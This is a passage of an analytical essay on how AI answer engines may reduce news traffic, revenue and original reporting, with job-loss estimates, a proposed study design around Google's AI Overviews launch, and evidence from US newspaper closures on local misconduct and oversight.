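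Zhao and Berman cite two other studies that found fewer contributions. Burtch and colleagues (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, especially on subjects that ChatGPT handled well, but none in comparable Reddit communities, where social ties may have kept people involved. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that, among new and popular Wikipedia articles, editing fell more on those that resembled what ChatGPT could write than on those that didn't. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured a loss of search visits to Wikipedia, which is separate evidence because they didn't measure editing.

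The 25% fall on Stack Overflow doesn't justify expecting the same fall in journalism, because Stack Overflow's users produce its content. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the site immediately has one fewer question, whether or not it loses money. Someone who reads an AI Overview about a lawsuit was never going to report on it, so any effect on reporting would have to come through the publisher's lost revenue.

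Volunteers and salaried reporters also have different motives. Volunteers often contribute for recognition or companionship, and may stop when fewer people read their work. A salaried reporter keeps working until a manager changes the budget, which may take a year or more. But losing a reporter may be harder to reverse, because a reporter who loses a job may take years of knowledge and contacts into another profession, while a volunteer can return with a single edit.

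### What could replace the lost money

Publishers mention subscriptions most often as a replacement for lost revenue. A publisher that lost $150,000 of its $10 million annual revenue would need 1,500 more subscribers paying $100 a year to make up the loss. A national newspaper could probably find them, but a small-town one might not, since only about one American in five pays for any online news. Losing search visits may also make subscribers harder to recruit.

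The earlier shocks give little reason to expect readers to make up the lost revenue. French newspapers lost sales revenue as well as advertising. In the United States, an earlier study by Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu found that newspapers raised subscription prices after Craigslist arrived. But Djourelova and colleagues, with more complete data, found no increase in prices and a fall in circulation.

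AI companies also pay some publishers for licences, but the largest known deals are small compared with the publishers' revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's five-year deal with the Journal's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's products. That is about $50 million a year, or 0.5% of News Corp's annual revenue of about $10 billion. In 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, just under 1% of the Times's revenue. Google was running licensing pilots and payment tests by October 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

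Deals with AI companies favour publishers with large archives, famous names and lawyers. Publishers do not have to spend the money on reporting, and the income may create a conflict of interest for newsrooms that cover those companies.

Philanthropy can't replace the advertising revenue that the whole newspaper industry has lost. US newspapers' annual advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010, according to VoxEU. Donors often support new digital outlets, but 90% of the communities that have lost a newspaper have not gained a digital replacement, according to *Research on Local News*, a summary by the campaign group Rebuild Local News. Reporting on AI developers costs much less. If a specialist reporter costs $150,000 a year, donors could fund 50 of them for $7.5 million.

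AI could also make reporting cheaper. The story in the earlier example, which costs $11,500 and earns $11,160, would be profitable again if it cost 3% less. Software that transcribes interviews or searches court filings could plausibly save that much. However, AI saves even more on rewriting other people's stories, since that needs no sources or travel. If rivals can copy a scoop within minutes, the newsroom that found it has less time to benefit. Cheaper production could therefore increase the number of articles without increasing original reporting.

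### From lost visits to lost jobs

We can combine these findings into a rough estimate of how many newsroom jobs answer engines put at risk. The hardest step is converting lost revenue into lost jobs, because the Craigslist study measured jobs but not revenue. Newspapers that relied on classified ads cut about 14% of their jobs. If classified ads brought in 30% of their revenue and Craigslist took all of it, they cut 0.47% of jobs for each 1% of total revenue lost. The job cuts per 1% of revenue rise to 1.4% if Craigslist took a third of the classified revenue, and to 2.8% if it took a sixth.

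The higher ratios look more realistic. Seamans and Zhu estimated that advertisers saved $5 billion by using Craigslist between 2000 and 2007, according to The Week's *Craigslist took nearly $1 billion a year away from dying newspapers*. Classified ads brought in almost $20 billion in 2000, so the savings were only about 3% of eight years of classified revenue at that level. Losses must have been heavier where Craigslist had opened, but they were probably far from total.

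The French results point to a similar ratio. Advertising supplied 47% of newspapers' revenue on average, so losing 24% of it would reduce total revenue by about 11%. The fall in sales brings the loss to about 18%. The number of journalists fell by 21%, or 1.2% to 1.9% for each 1% of revenue lost, depending on whether the lost sales count as part of the original shock. Staff numbers can fall faster than revenue because some costs are fixed. If a newspaper can't quickly reduce half its costs, such as printing presses and rent, it has to cut the other half by 2% to save 1% overall.

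The table applies three sets of assumptions to a newsroom. Multiplying the first three rows gives the revenue lost, and multiplying that by the fourth gives the staff lost.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search visits lost to answer engines | 5% | 16% | 40% |
| Share of all visits that come from search | 12% | 19% | 35% |
| Share of revenue that varies with visits | 25% | 50% | 100% |
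| Staff cut for each 1% of revenue lost | 0.47% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| **Revenue lost** | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |
| **Staff lost** | 0.07% | 2.1% | 39% |

The figures in the first row are the estimated loss on trending searches, the loss across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and the latest annual fall in publishers' Google traffic. Using the third figure assumes that answer engines caused the entire fall, which they almost certainly did not. But traffic may keep falling. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports a forecast that eight UK publishers will lose half of their Google search traffic by the third quarter of 2027.

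In the second row, 12% and 19% are recent averages for groups of publishers, and 35% is an assumption for a site that depends heavily on search. The 19% is somewhat too high because it includes Google's Discover feed. But both averages date from after publishers had lost some search traffic, so search's original share was probably larger. The third row is guesswork, because publishers rarely reveal how much of their revenue depends on visits.

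The calculation also assumes that:

- a visit from search earns as much as any other visit;
- the loss is permanent, and no new income replaces it;
- managers respond as American newspaper managers did in the 2000s;
- a large loss of revenue has the same proportional effect as a small one.

In the middle case, a licence worth 1% of revenue would make up about two-thirds of the loss, but few publishers have one. The last assumption matters most in the high case. A website has no printing presses, so its staff cuts may be closer to its 14% loss of revenue than to 39%.

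A newsroom of 100 people would lose about two jobs in the middle case, 39 in the high case and probably none in the low case. Raising only the assumed share of search visits lost to answer engines, from 16% to 40%, would increase the middle estimate most, from 2.1% of staff to 5.3%. Raising any other single assumption to its high value would increase the estimate to between 3.9% and 4.3%.

Specialists may be at greater risk than these averages suggest. After Craigslist arrived, newspapers lost politics editors at about 1.7 times the rate they lost all listed jobs. If 100 newsrooms each had one reporter covering AI, and managers treated those reporters the same way, about four newsrooms would lose theirs in the middle case and about two-thirds would in the high case. Technology and business sites that depend on search traffic and advertising are closest to the high case, and they are also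 more likely than a general newspaper to employ a reporter who covers AI.

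## How a policy shock could reveal the effect on original reporting

The estimates of lost newsroom jobs in the previous section range from almost nothing to 39% because they combine separate studies of visits, revenue and staff. A single study could follow the same outlets and track how a change in visits affects their revenue, staff and original reporting. It would need a way to measure original reporting across many outlets, and a policy shock, meaning a sudden change in law or in a platform's rules that alters publishers' traffic for reasons unrelated to their journalism.

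### How economists measured originality in French news

Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected what 86 French outlets, including the news agency AFP, published online in 2013. They processed these 2.5 million documents in three steps:

1. They grouped documents into events. An algorithm described each document by how prominent each word was compared with its use in the whole collection, then joined the documents that were most alike. An event closed after a day without a new document. The researchers kept only events with more than ten documents from at least two outlets, which left 25,215.
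2. They used publication times to find which outlet broke each story and how quickly the others followed.
3. They compared each article with every earlier article in the same event and marked the passages that matched word for word. The rest counted as original.

A quarter of stories reached another outlet's readers in under four minutes, although the average was 169 minutes. About 33% of the text was original. Much of the copying was legitimate, because outlets pay agencies for the right to reprint their stories. Excluding agency copy, an average of 16% of the text still came from competitors, and only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied.

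Readers seem to have favored outlets that did original reporting. Among articles on the same event, one that was 50 percentage points more original got about 40% more shares on Facebook and an estimated 45% more readers. Original text made up a third of the content but 45% to 61% of what people read. These reader numbers are uncertain because Cagé and colleagues estimated them from social media shares. Editors may also put their best reporters on the angles they expect to be popular, in which case originality doesn't explain all of the extra readers.

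An answer engine could weaken this reward. When French outlets copied an article, they reproduced only 9.4% of it on average, so readers had a reason to look for the original. Readers have less reason to look for it if they can ask an answer engine follow-up questions.

The French method misses stories that nobody else picks up. The events contain more than half of the documents from national newspapers, radio and television, but only 20% of those from local newspapers. The events often exclude one-off investigations too. That would be a serious gap in a study of oversight, since a newspaper might be the only outlet to report that its city's face-recognition system doesn't work.

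### Why matching text no longer works

Cagé and colleagues acknowledge that their test catches only exact copying. In 2013 a journalist had to spend time rewording a rival's story, but a language model can now do it in seconds.

Suppose a newsroom publishes 100 articles of equal length a month, of which 40 are its own reporting and 60 are pasted agency copy. The test would rate its output as 40% original. The newsroom then loses revenue, lays off half its reporters, and publishes 20 articles of its own and 80 agency articles that AI has reworded. The test would now rate almost 100% as original. A study that relied on matching text could therefore find that losing revenue increases original reporting, even though the newsroom's own reporting fell by half.

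A better measure would capture what a newsroom found out, regardless of wording, for example by counting the facts it was first to report. A language model can list the factual claims in each article and match those that mean the same thing, so that "the city ended the contract" and "officials cancelled the deal" count as one fact. Each fact would be credited to the first outlet to publish it, unless the fact had already appeared in a press release or an agency report. The count would include exclusives that no rival followed up.

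Publication times don't always show whether an outlet copied a fact. If two outlets publish the same fact three minutes apart, one may have copied the other, or both may have been at the same press conference. Researchers could leave out facts that several outlets published within an hour, unless later articles credit one of them. This would exclude some real scoops, but that matters little if it excludes the same share before and after the shock. Researchers would also have to sort facts by subject, because otherwise a football score would count as much as a failed safety test.

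Requests for public records could also be used to measure original reporting. Some public bodies publish logs of the requests they receive and who made them. These show a newsroom's effort months before an article appears, and rewording other people's stories doesn't add to them. But AI can draft hundreds of requests, so it would be safer to count only those that led to a published story. Private AI developers generally don't have to answer such requests, so the logs would be more useful for measuring reporting on governments that use AI than reporting on the developers.

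Researchers could also count the named sources in an article whose quotes hadn't appeared anywhere before. An honest rewrite has to leave quotations intact, so text matching can still detect reused ones. This measure would miss reporting that relies on anonymous insiders, as stories about AI developers often do.

Each measure has different weaknesses, so a fall in all three would be more convincing than a fall in one. Experienced journalists could also grade a random sample of articles without knowing how much each outlet depended on search.

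### Which changes publishers could not choose

Five recent changes might serve as the shock. The dates below come mainly from PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* and the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decision *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

| Change | Who it affects | When | Do publishers choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of AI Overviews | Outlets with readers in each country | US in May 2024; UK, India, Japan and others in August 2024; EU from early 2025 | No |
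| Google's opt-out from AI features | Any website | UK test from June 3, 2026; all sites from August 31 | Yes |
| UK conduct requirement | Publishers anywhere, for answers shown to UK users | Most duties from December 3, 2026; page-level control by March 3, 2027 | Google must comply, but publishers choose whether to use the controls |
| European Commission inquiry | Nobody's traffic so far | Opened in December 2025 | Depends on the outcome |
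| Google's News AI licensing pilot | About 400 publishers | Running by October 2026 | Yes, if Google agrees |

The launch of AI Overviews is the best candidate. Publishers couldn't prevent it, and it should have hurt them roughly in proportion to how much they relied on search. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* explains that the company's older controls over excerpts also apply to AI Overviews, so a publisher could keep its own text out of the summaries by giving up the excerpts in its ordinary search listings. But Google could still show summaries based on other sites. American newsrooms have also had enough time to respond to the launch. Researchers could start now, because they can measure past reporting from outlets' archives.

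The opt-out is less useful, partly because publishers choose whether to use it. A site that opts out disappears from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover within a few days. But as PPC Land notes, Google can still answer the same question from other sites, whose content may be similar, so the publisher loses its citation while the answer that competes with its article usually remains. Comparing sites that opt out with sites that stay would therefore measure the benefit of being cited rather than the effect of answer engines on journalism.

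One site that opted out has tried to measure that value, estimating that Google's AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). A single site can't show what is typical, and the figure doesn't include readers the site had already lost to AI answers.

The effect of the UK requirement is hard to measure by comparing British and foreign publishers, because neither group is clearly unaffected. The requirement obliges Google to give publishers control over the use of their content in AI answers, tell them how many clicks they get, and attribute their content clearly. The CMA extended these rights to publishers in every country, for answers shown to UK users, partly because a publisher that withdrew might otherwise lose traffic to rivals that couldn't. Google has also made the opt-out available worldwide, and on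 December 1 it began giving click data to sites everywhere, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*.

With control over individual pages, a publisher could run a good experiment on visits by withdrawing a random half of its articles from AI features and comparing how many readers each half got. The experiment couldn't measure the effect on reporting, because the same newsroom produces both halves.

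The European inquiry may eventually produce a more useful shock. In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). The inquiry alone doesn't change publishers' traffic, but an order against Google could.

Abu-Fadel reports that participants in the licensing pilot include the Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times. Publishers like these probably differ from others in ways that also affect how much they report. If Google had to pay every publisher under a fixed formula, researchers could learn much more about whether restoring revenue restores reporting. The CMA has said that it will, if needed, bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers, but it hasn't ordered any payments.

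### The regression

For a single country where Google launched AI Overviews on a known date, the basic regression is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β(Sᵢ × Lₜ) + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the amount of original reporting by outlet i in month t, as a percentage of that outlet's monthly average in a baseline year before the launch.
- αᵢ is the outlet effect, which removes lasting differences between outlets.
- γₜ is the month effect, which removes anything that moves all outlets equally in a given month, such as an election.
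- Sᵢ is the share of the outlet's visits that came from search in the baseline year, from 0 to 1.
- Lₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards.
- β is the effect the study is looking for. It compares an outlet that got all its visits from search with one that got none.
- εᵢₜ is everything else that affects the outlet that month.

Each outlet's share of readers from search has to be measured with data from before the launch. Otherwise, an outlet that lost most of its search readers would look as if it had never depended much on them.

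Suppose one outlet got 35% of its visits from search and another got 10%. After the launch, original reporting falls by 9% at the first and 4% at the second. The first outlet's search share is 25 percentage points higher and its decline is 5 points larger, so β is −5 / 0.25, or −20. At an outlet that got 19% of its visits from search, the launch would have cut original reporting by 0.19 × 20, or 3.8%. The remaining 2 points of decline at each of the first two outlets are counted in the month effect. If answer engines caused some of that too, perhaps because people asked a chatbot instead of going directly to a newspaper's site, β would not include it.

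Researchers should run the same regression with visits and then revenue as Y, to find out which step in the causal chain fails, if any does. Publishers' own traffic records would suit this better than Google's new reports on its AI features. Those reports have shown how often a site appears only since June 2026, and clicks only since December, so they contain nothing from before the launch. They also can't show how much traffic AI has displaced, as Wilson-Beales (2026) points out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*. If an answer cites only other sites, the lost visit doesn't appear in the publisher's report.

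### How many outlets the study would need

In the previous section's middle case, an outlet that got all its visits from search would lose about 11% of its staff. If original reporting falls in proportion to staff, β should be about −11.

Suppose that an outlet's reporting typically changes by 20 points between the baseline and the period after the launch for unrelated reasons, and that search shares have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Both numbers are guesses. The study would then need about 1,700 outlets to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which is close to the number of newspapers in the Craigslist study. With only 86 outlets, as in the French study, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be a β of about −50, or a fall in reporting of nearly 10% at an outlet that gets 19% of its visits from search.

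If 1,700 outlets each published about 30,000 documents a year, the average for the French outlets, they would publish about 50 million a year in total. Researchers could limit detailed analysis to a random sample of articles from each outlet. They would list the facts in those articles and search the full archive only to check whether anyone had published them earlier.

### What could make the answer wrong

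The problem with studying the opt-out is that publishers choose whether to use it. Many have been waiting for click data before deciding. "Everyone is holding off", says the chief executive of one British publisher in Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*. Now that the data are arriving, the publishers that find they get few clicks from AI features have the least to lose by leaving. Those that leave will then differ from those that stay in how AI features affect them, which is what the study is meant to measure. Comparing all publishers before and after the opt-out became available would avoid this, but almost none have used it. If 0.5% of publishers left and each increased its reporting by 10%, the average would rise by only 0.05%.

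The launch of AI Overviews has a milder version of the same problem. Publishers had no say in the launch, but they had already chosen how much to rely on search. Outlets that relied on search more may have had more advertising and fewer subscribers, and may have been declining anyway. Researchers can check for an earlier decline by estimating a separate β for each quarter before and after the launch. If search-dependent outlets were already falling behind, the later estimates would be weak evidence of the launch's effect.

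Some newsrooms may also have cut jobs before AI Overviews launched in the US because they expected to lose traffic. Google had shown a first version in May 2023, a year before the launch. If newsrooms did cut jobs during that year, using it as the baseline would make the effect look too small, so the baseline should end in April 2023 and the regression should leave out the following twelve months. Publishers in other countries had even more warning, since they could watch what happened in the United States.

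Spillovers could make the effect look too big. Suppose two newspapers in a city each break 40 stories a year. The one that depends on search cuts back to 34, and its rival picks up the six it missed and breaks 46. The regression would show a gap of 12 stories, although the city still gets 80. Researchers should also count the distinct facts reported in each city, or on each subject, and test whether the total falls more where outlets depended more on search. Spillovers could also make the effect look too small, because a newspaper with few search visits may lose readers when its rival breaks fewer scoops for it to rewrite.

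Google's ranking changes, such as the major one in August 2024, also affect search-dependent outlets most. The wording of searches offers a way to separate their effects from those of Overviews, because Overviews appear much more often on searches phrased as questions. If Overviews are responsible, outlets that people used to find by asking questions should lose more than equally search-dependent outlets that people found by typing names and topics. There is no obvious reason why a ranking change would produce that pattern, although it could favour some kinds of article over others.

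Another solution is to compare countries. Researchers could add terms to the regression that let search-dependent outlets everywhere rise or fall together each month, along with separate month effects for each country. A worldwide ranking change would then not affect β, which would depend only on when Google launched Overviews in each country. But this comparison works for less than a year, from the US launch until Overviews began reaching the EU. After that, EU outlets no longer show what would have happened without Overviews.

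Newsrooms may take longer than that to respond. Publishers set budgets annually, may use their savings first, and can let investigations already under way finish. The cleanest comparison therefore probably covers too short a period to capture their response, while a longer one requires assuming that search-dependent outlets would otherwise have followed the same trend as other outlets. Counting records requests might help, since a newsroom that no longer starts investigations should file fewer requests long before it runs out of stories to publish.

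Over several years, some outlets will close. Researchers have to keep them in the data and count their original reporting as zero. Dropping them would remove the largest losses from the study, and the surviving outlets might look healthy.

### Which results would count for or against the claim

The researchers should publish their measures and thresholds before they look at the results, because a study with several outcomes and shocks offers many chances to pick a convenient answer. The main possibilities are:

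| What search-dependent outlets do, compared with others | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Visits, revenue and original reporting all fall further, starting after the launch | Strong support for the claim |
| Visits fall further but revenue doesn't | Lost visits don't cut revenue |
| Visits and revenue fall further but original reporting clearly doesn't | Lost revenue doesn't cut original reporting, at least over that period |
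| Original reporting falls further but visits don't | Something other than lost visits is responsible |
| Original reporting was already falling further before the launch | The comparison is unreliable |
| Original reporting falls further, but rivals make up the difference | Reporting has moved, not disappeared |

A finding of "no significant effect" would count against the claim only if the estimate were precise. With 1,700 outlets and the assumptions above, an estimate of zero would rule out falls in original reporting larger than about 1.5% at an outlet that gets 19% of its visits from search. With 86 outlets, it would rule out only falls larger than about 7%, so original reporting could still have fallen three times as much as in the middle case.

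Original reporting could also rise at the outlets most exposed to answer engines. Google recommends "unique, non-commodity content" in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, and some publishers may decide that exclusive reporting is the best way to attract subscribers when AI can summarise everything else. If these outlets did more original reporting while their revenue fell, that would be good evidence against the third link in the chain.

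A change in reporting on AI developers would be much harder to detect. If the average outlet broke two such stories a year, a 2% fall would mean one fewer story per outlet every 25 years. Across 1,700 outlets, the annual total would drop by 68, from 3,400 to 3,332, but a total of that size can easily vary by about 58 from one year to the next by chance.

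## What newspaper closures show about the monitoring of companies and officials

Economists have compared misconduct by companies and officials before and after the newspapers that covered them closed. These comparisons are the closest available evidence on the fourth link in the chain, that less reporting weakens scrutiny. They mostly involve local newspapers in the United States, and none concerns AI. A closure is also a far bigger loss than the 2% of jobs that the earlier middle estimate put at risk.

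### Misconduct and borrowing costs after a closure

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines 33 closures of US daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015. It uses a database of federal penalties to follow 10,647 sites, such as factories, shops and warehouses, that belonged to listed companies and had broken a federal rule at least once. About 1,360 of these sites were in counties that lost a newspaper. Over the three years after a closure, violations at those sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to sites elsewhere.

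These percentages are hard to interpret because most sites have no violations in a typical year. To include the zeros, Heese and colleagues added one to each number and took the logarithm. On that scale, going from no violations to one counts as 0.69, and going from no penalty to the median of about $15,000 counts as 9.6. If 1.6 more sites in every 100 had a violation each year, with the median penalty, the average would rise by 0.011 for violations and 0.154 for penalties, close to the published 1.1% and 15.2%. Since sites averaged about 16 violations per 100 a year, the true increase in violations could be around 10%. This example assumes the same penalty for each added violation, so the gap between the two published figures doesn't show that violations became more serious, although Heese and colleagues infer that it does.

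Li, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *When Spotlights Fade*, examined the records of about 950,000 US financial advisers. They counted events such as a settled customer complaint, a dismissal after allegations or a regulator's penalty. In an average year, about 72 advisers in 10,000 had one. After a local newspaper closed, the rate rose by about 14 in 10,000, or 19%, relative to advisers in other counties. When the researchers compared them only with advisers in similar counties within 75 miles, the rise was about 6 in 10,000, or 8%.

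Corruption also seems to rise after newspapers close. Matherly and Greenwood, in *No News is Bad News*, looked at 65 closures of major US dailies and found that federal corruption charges per person rose by 6.8% in the affected court districts. Their broad definition of corruption includes fraud and embezzlement as well as bribery. They found a larger increase in Brazil, but that estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level.

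*Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) estimates how newspaper closures affect the interest rates that local governments pay when they borrow. From three years after a county lost a newspaper, interest rates on its new bonds were about 0.055 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have been. The increase was about 0.11 points for bonds that rely on income from a specific project. A widely quoted cost of $650,000 per bond issue assumes an increase of 0.1 points on $65 million over ten years. At 0.055 points, the cost would be about $360,000.

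Lenders had some reason to worry. Gao and colleagues found that after a newspaper closed, local governments employed about four more people per 1,000 residents and county deficits grew by about $53 per resident. Interest rates did not rise significantly on bonds insured against default, which suggests that lenders were reacting partly to a higher risk of default.

### When nobody notices the misconduct

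Penalties, complaints and criminal charges exist only if somebody detects an offence. A newspaper closure could increase misconduct while reducing detection, so the number of recorded offences could fall even as misconduct rises. Suppose companies in a town break the law 100 times a year and regulators detect half of the violations. After the newspaper closes, violations rise to 120, but regulators get fewer leads and detect only 40% of violations. The number on record falls from 50 to 48.

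The newspaper in Bell, California, a small city near Los Angeles, shut down in the late 1990s, as Gao and colleagues recount. The town manager's salary was $72,000 a year when he started in 1993 and $787,637 when Los Angeles Times reporters investigated in 2010. Two months later, prosecutors charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million. A study that counted charges would have found nothing wrong in Bell for about a decade after its newspaper closed.

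Heese and colleagues therefore consider their estimates a likely lower bound. They are right if closures reduce detection or leave it unchanged, but detection could also improve. Li and colleagues consider whether brokerage firms had influenced local newspapers, so that investors became more alert once those newspapers were gone. If so, the increase should come mainly from customers' complaints, but cases started by customers rose by 15%, less than the 22% rise in cases started by employers or authorities. Misconduct also rose by similar amounts near the offices of the industry's regulator, FINRA, and far from them.

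Two other results from Heese and colleagues suggest that companies did behave worse. Workplace safety inspections didn't change significantly after closures, so extra inspections probably don't explain the extra violations. Toxic releases also rose by about 18% at the sites that had to report them. Companies report these releases themselves, so the figures don't depend on inspectors, although a company that feared exposure less might also report less honestly.

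Some increases in recorded misconduct came too soon after newspapers closed to be easily explained as responses to the closures. Matherly and Greenwood matched about 1% of their corruption cases to court documents and found that the illegal activity had begun, on average, nine years before the charges. This probably exaggerates the delay, because they used the earliest date in each document. But corruption charges had already risen significantly two years after a closure, and the conduct behind many of those charges must have begun while the newspaper was still publishing. Financial advisers' recorded misconduct rose in the same year as the closure, although customer disputes usually take time to settle. Some of these early increases may reflect better detection or other local changes. The increase in corruption charges after nine years, of about 20%, is easier to explain as a response to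 the closure.

Prosecution counts are especially ambiguous, since a newsroom can lower them by deterring corruption or raise them by helping to expose it. *How Loud Does the Watchdog Bark?* (Usher and Kim-Leffingwell, 2024) also used federal corruption prosecutions. According to The Journalist's Resource, it found no statistically significant relationship between prosecutions and newspaper employment in a court district, but a strong connection between prosecutions and nonprofit newsrooms, especially well-funded ones. Matherly and Greenwood found no significant change in corruption charges when nonprofit newsrooms opened.

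Borrowing costs avoid this problem because lenders set them without waiting for a prosecution. But lenders may also charge more because they know less about a town, even if its officials are as honest as before. Gao and colleagues also found signs of this. The prices investors paid for the same bond varied about 5% more after a closure.

### Whether the town was already in trouble

Newspapers tend to close when local business is bad. Struggling companies may then be more tempted to cut corners, and struggling towns are riskier borrowers. Researchers adjusted for unemployment and similar conditions, but a closure might still coincide with problems not measured in the statistics.

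Comparing neighbouring counties is one of the better ways to separate the effect of a newspaper closure from that of a regional downturn, which should affect both counties. Gao and colleagues paired each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbour of similar population that had its own newspaper. Borrowing costs rose by 0.073 points more in the county with the closure. They rose by about 0.10 points where few newspapers were left, but did not change significantly where there were many. Heese and colleagues likewise found that violations rose mainly where there were few local newspapers.

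The financial adviser estimate is less stable. It fell from 19% to about 10% when Li and colleagues changed how they combined closures from different years, and to 8% when they also limited the comparison to similar counties within 75 miles. With a 50-mile limit, the result was statistically significant only at the 90% confidence level. The estimates of 8% and about 10% are safer to rely on than the 19% estimate.

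Heese and colleagues also assigned random closure dates to the affected newspapers 1,000 times and found no effect on average. But random dates would also have shown no effect if something else, such as a factory shutdown, had caused both the closure and the misconduct. A more useful check compares sites in the same county, because they share a local economy. Violations rose mainly at sites owned by large companies and by companies that local newspapers had covered often, which is consistent with the loss of coverage causing the increase. But these differences were significant only at the 90% level.

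Heese and colleagues also used the arrival of Craigslist to isolate closures unrelated to local misconduct, as did Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that its arrival made a closure about 10 percentage points more likely, and that the resulting closures raised borrowing costs by 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points. However, the Craigslist study described earlier found no measurable effect on the number of newspapers. Different definitions of closure may explain some of this disagreement, because Gao and colleagues count a newspaper as closed if it starts printing fewer than four days a week.

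Craigslist also caused cuts at newspapers that survived. If those cuts weakened monitoring too, this method counts their effect as part of the effect of closures and so overestimates how much each closure matters. This flaw is less important for answer engines, because they would also take revenue from many newspapers at once, closing some and shrinking others. The relevant effect is therefore the combined effect of closures and cuts.

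Other evidence suggests that monitoring can suffer even when a newspaper stays open. About half of the newspapers that dropped out of Gao and colleagues' data had only reduced the number of days they printed, and leaving these cases out didn't significantly change the main results. In newspapers that later closed, articles about local government budgets had already fallen from about 150 a year to 80 in the final year. But when Heese and colleagues added mergers, switches to weekly printing and moves online to their list of closures, the estimated effect on misconduct became smaller.

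### Why a newspaper might prevent misconduct

The simplest explanation is that people behave better when they fear exposure. That would account for why violations rose most at companies that newspapers used to cover. Matherly and Greenwood suspect that corrupt officials feel safer after a closure, but they couldn't find strong evidence for it. They also found no support for the ideas that closures let less honest candidates win office or that newspapers had been auditing officials. Federal prosecutors told them that corruption cases come mainly from the FBI and other agencies. If newspapers rarely start these cases, officials who take more risks after a closure are underestimating their risk, and the effect might fade as others see them get caught.

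A newspaper can also worsen the consequences for people who have already been caught. Financial advisers with recorded misconduct were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to leave their firm by the following year. After a local newspaper closed, this gap shrank by about 7 points. Because the misconduct was already on record, the smaller gap is good evidence that publicity adds to the punishment, perhaps because clients who read about an adviser put pressure on the firm.

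Publicity may also push regulators to act. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in China with citizens' appeals about polluting companies. Public appeals on social media substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private appeals had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added likes and shares to the posts. This suggests regulators respond to the size of the audience as well as the information. An answer engine that spread a newspaper's findings to more people could therefore add to the pressure on regulators.

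Not every newspaper uses its influence. Heese and colleagues cite research showing that local newspapers report too favourably on local companies, which they rely on for advertising. They also cite a case study in which the local press was reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont over pollution. Gao and colleagues note that DuPont was by far the largest employer in the area. Coverage doesn't always change behaviour either. Another study they cite found that companies didn't adjust executives' pay in response to press coverage.

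### Why losing a local newspaper matters little to frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are few and well known. National newspapers, specialist outlets, investors and researchers follow them closely, so a small-town newspaper is unlikely to be the first to find out if one of them skips a safety test.

*When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* examines whether these wider audiences can take over from local newspapers. It covers 3,441 US listed companies from 1996 to 2014 and measures their social responsibility efforts, such as community and environmental projects. After local newspapers declined, companies increased these efforts if national newspapers, financial analysts or credit rating agencies followed them closely, and reduced them otherwise.

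This is weak evidence that well-known companies stay honest. The companies also issued more press releases about their good works, and a company can sponsor a school while breaking safety rules. *When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that companies, especially large ones with good reputations, became more likely to exaggerate their environmental record after local newspapers closed. AI developers also have reasons to exaggerate how safe their products are, but outside researchers can test many of those products from anywhere, whereas few people outside a town can check what a company does at its local plant.

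The closure studies therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if national and specialist outlets lost their AI reporters. The effect could be larger than any found in these studies, because a single reporter may cover several of the most important companies. It could also be small, because so many other people are watching those companies.

### Police forces, landlords and data centres

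Deployers are more like the companies and officials in the closure studies. A police force that buys face-recognition software, a school that uses AI to flag cheating, and a landlord that screens tenants with an algorithm all make their decisions locally. National reporters can cover only a few of them. The closure studies offer a partial match for each:

| Who uses AI | Closest evidence | Main difference |
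|---|---|---|
| Police forces and schools | Corruption charges and borrowing costs | These measure dishonesty and waste, not whether a system works |
| Hospitals and landlords that belong to listed companies | Violations and penalties | Harm from AI may not break any existing rule |
| Data centres | Violations and toxic releases | Many disputes concern permits and tax breaks, before the site opens |

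Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are the closest match in the AI industry to the sites where violations rose most after newspapers closed. Those were the local sites of large, well-covered companies, and data centres often belong to famous companies. National reporters may follow every product such a company launches without knowing how much water it uses in one county.

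Local officials usually discuss such projects at planning meetings, which few outsiders attend. Matherly and Greenwood quote David Simon, the creator of the television series *The Wire*, who told a Senate hearing in 2009 that online news wouldn't have filled the gap until he met a Huffington Post reporter at a Baltimore zoning board hearing. They found that online news sites didn't measurably offset the rise in corruption charges, which supports his doubts. However, a local newspaper might not be a tough critic. If a data centre becomes the county's biggest taxpayer, its owner could have the kind of influence DuPont had.

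Half of US counties have only one newspaper and hundreds have none, according to University of North Carolina research cited by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Counties with a single newspaper are the most exposed if answer engines reduce newspaper coverage, because closures had the largest effects where few newspapers remained.

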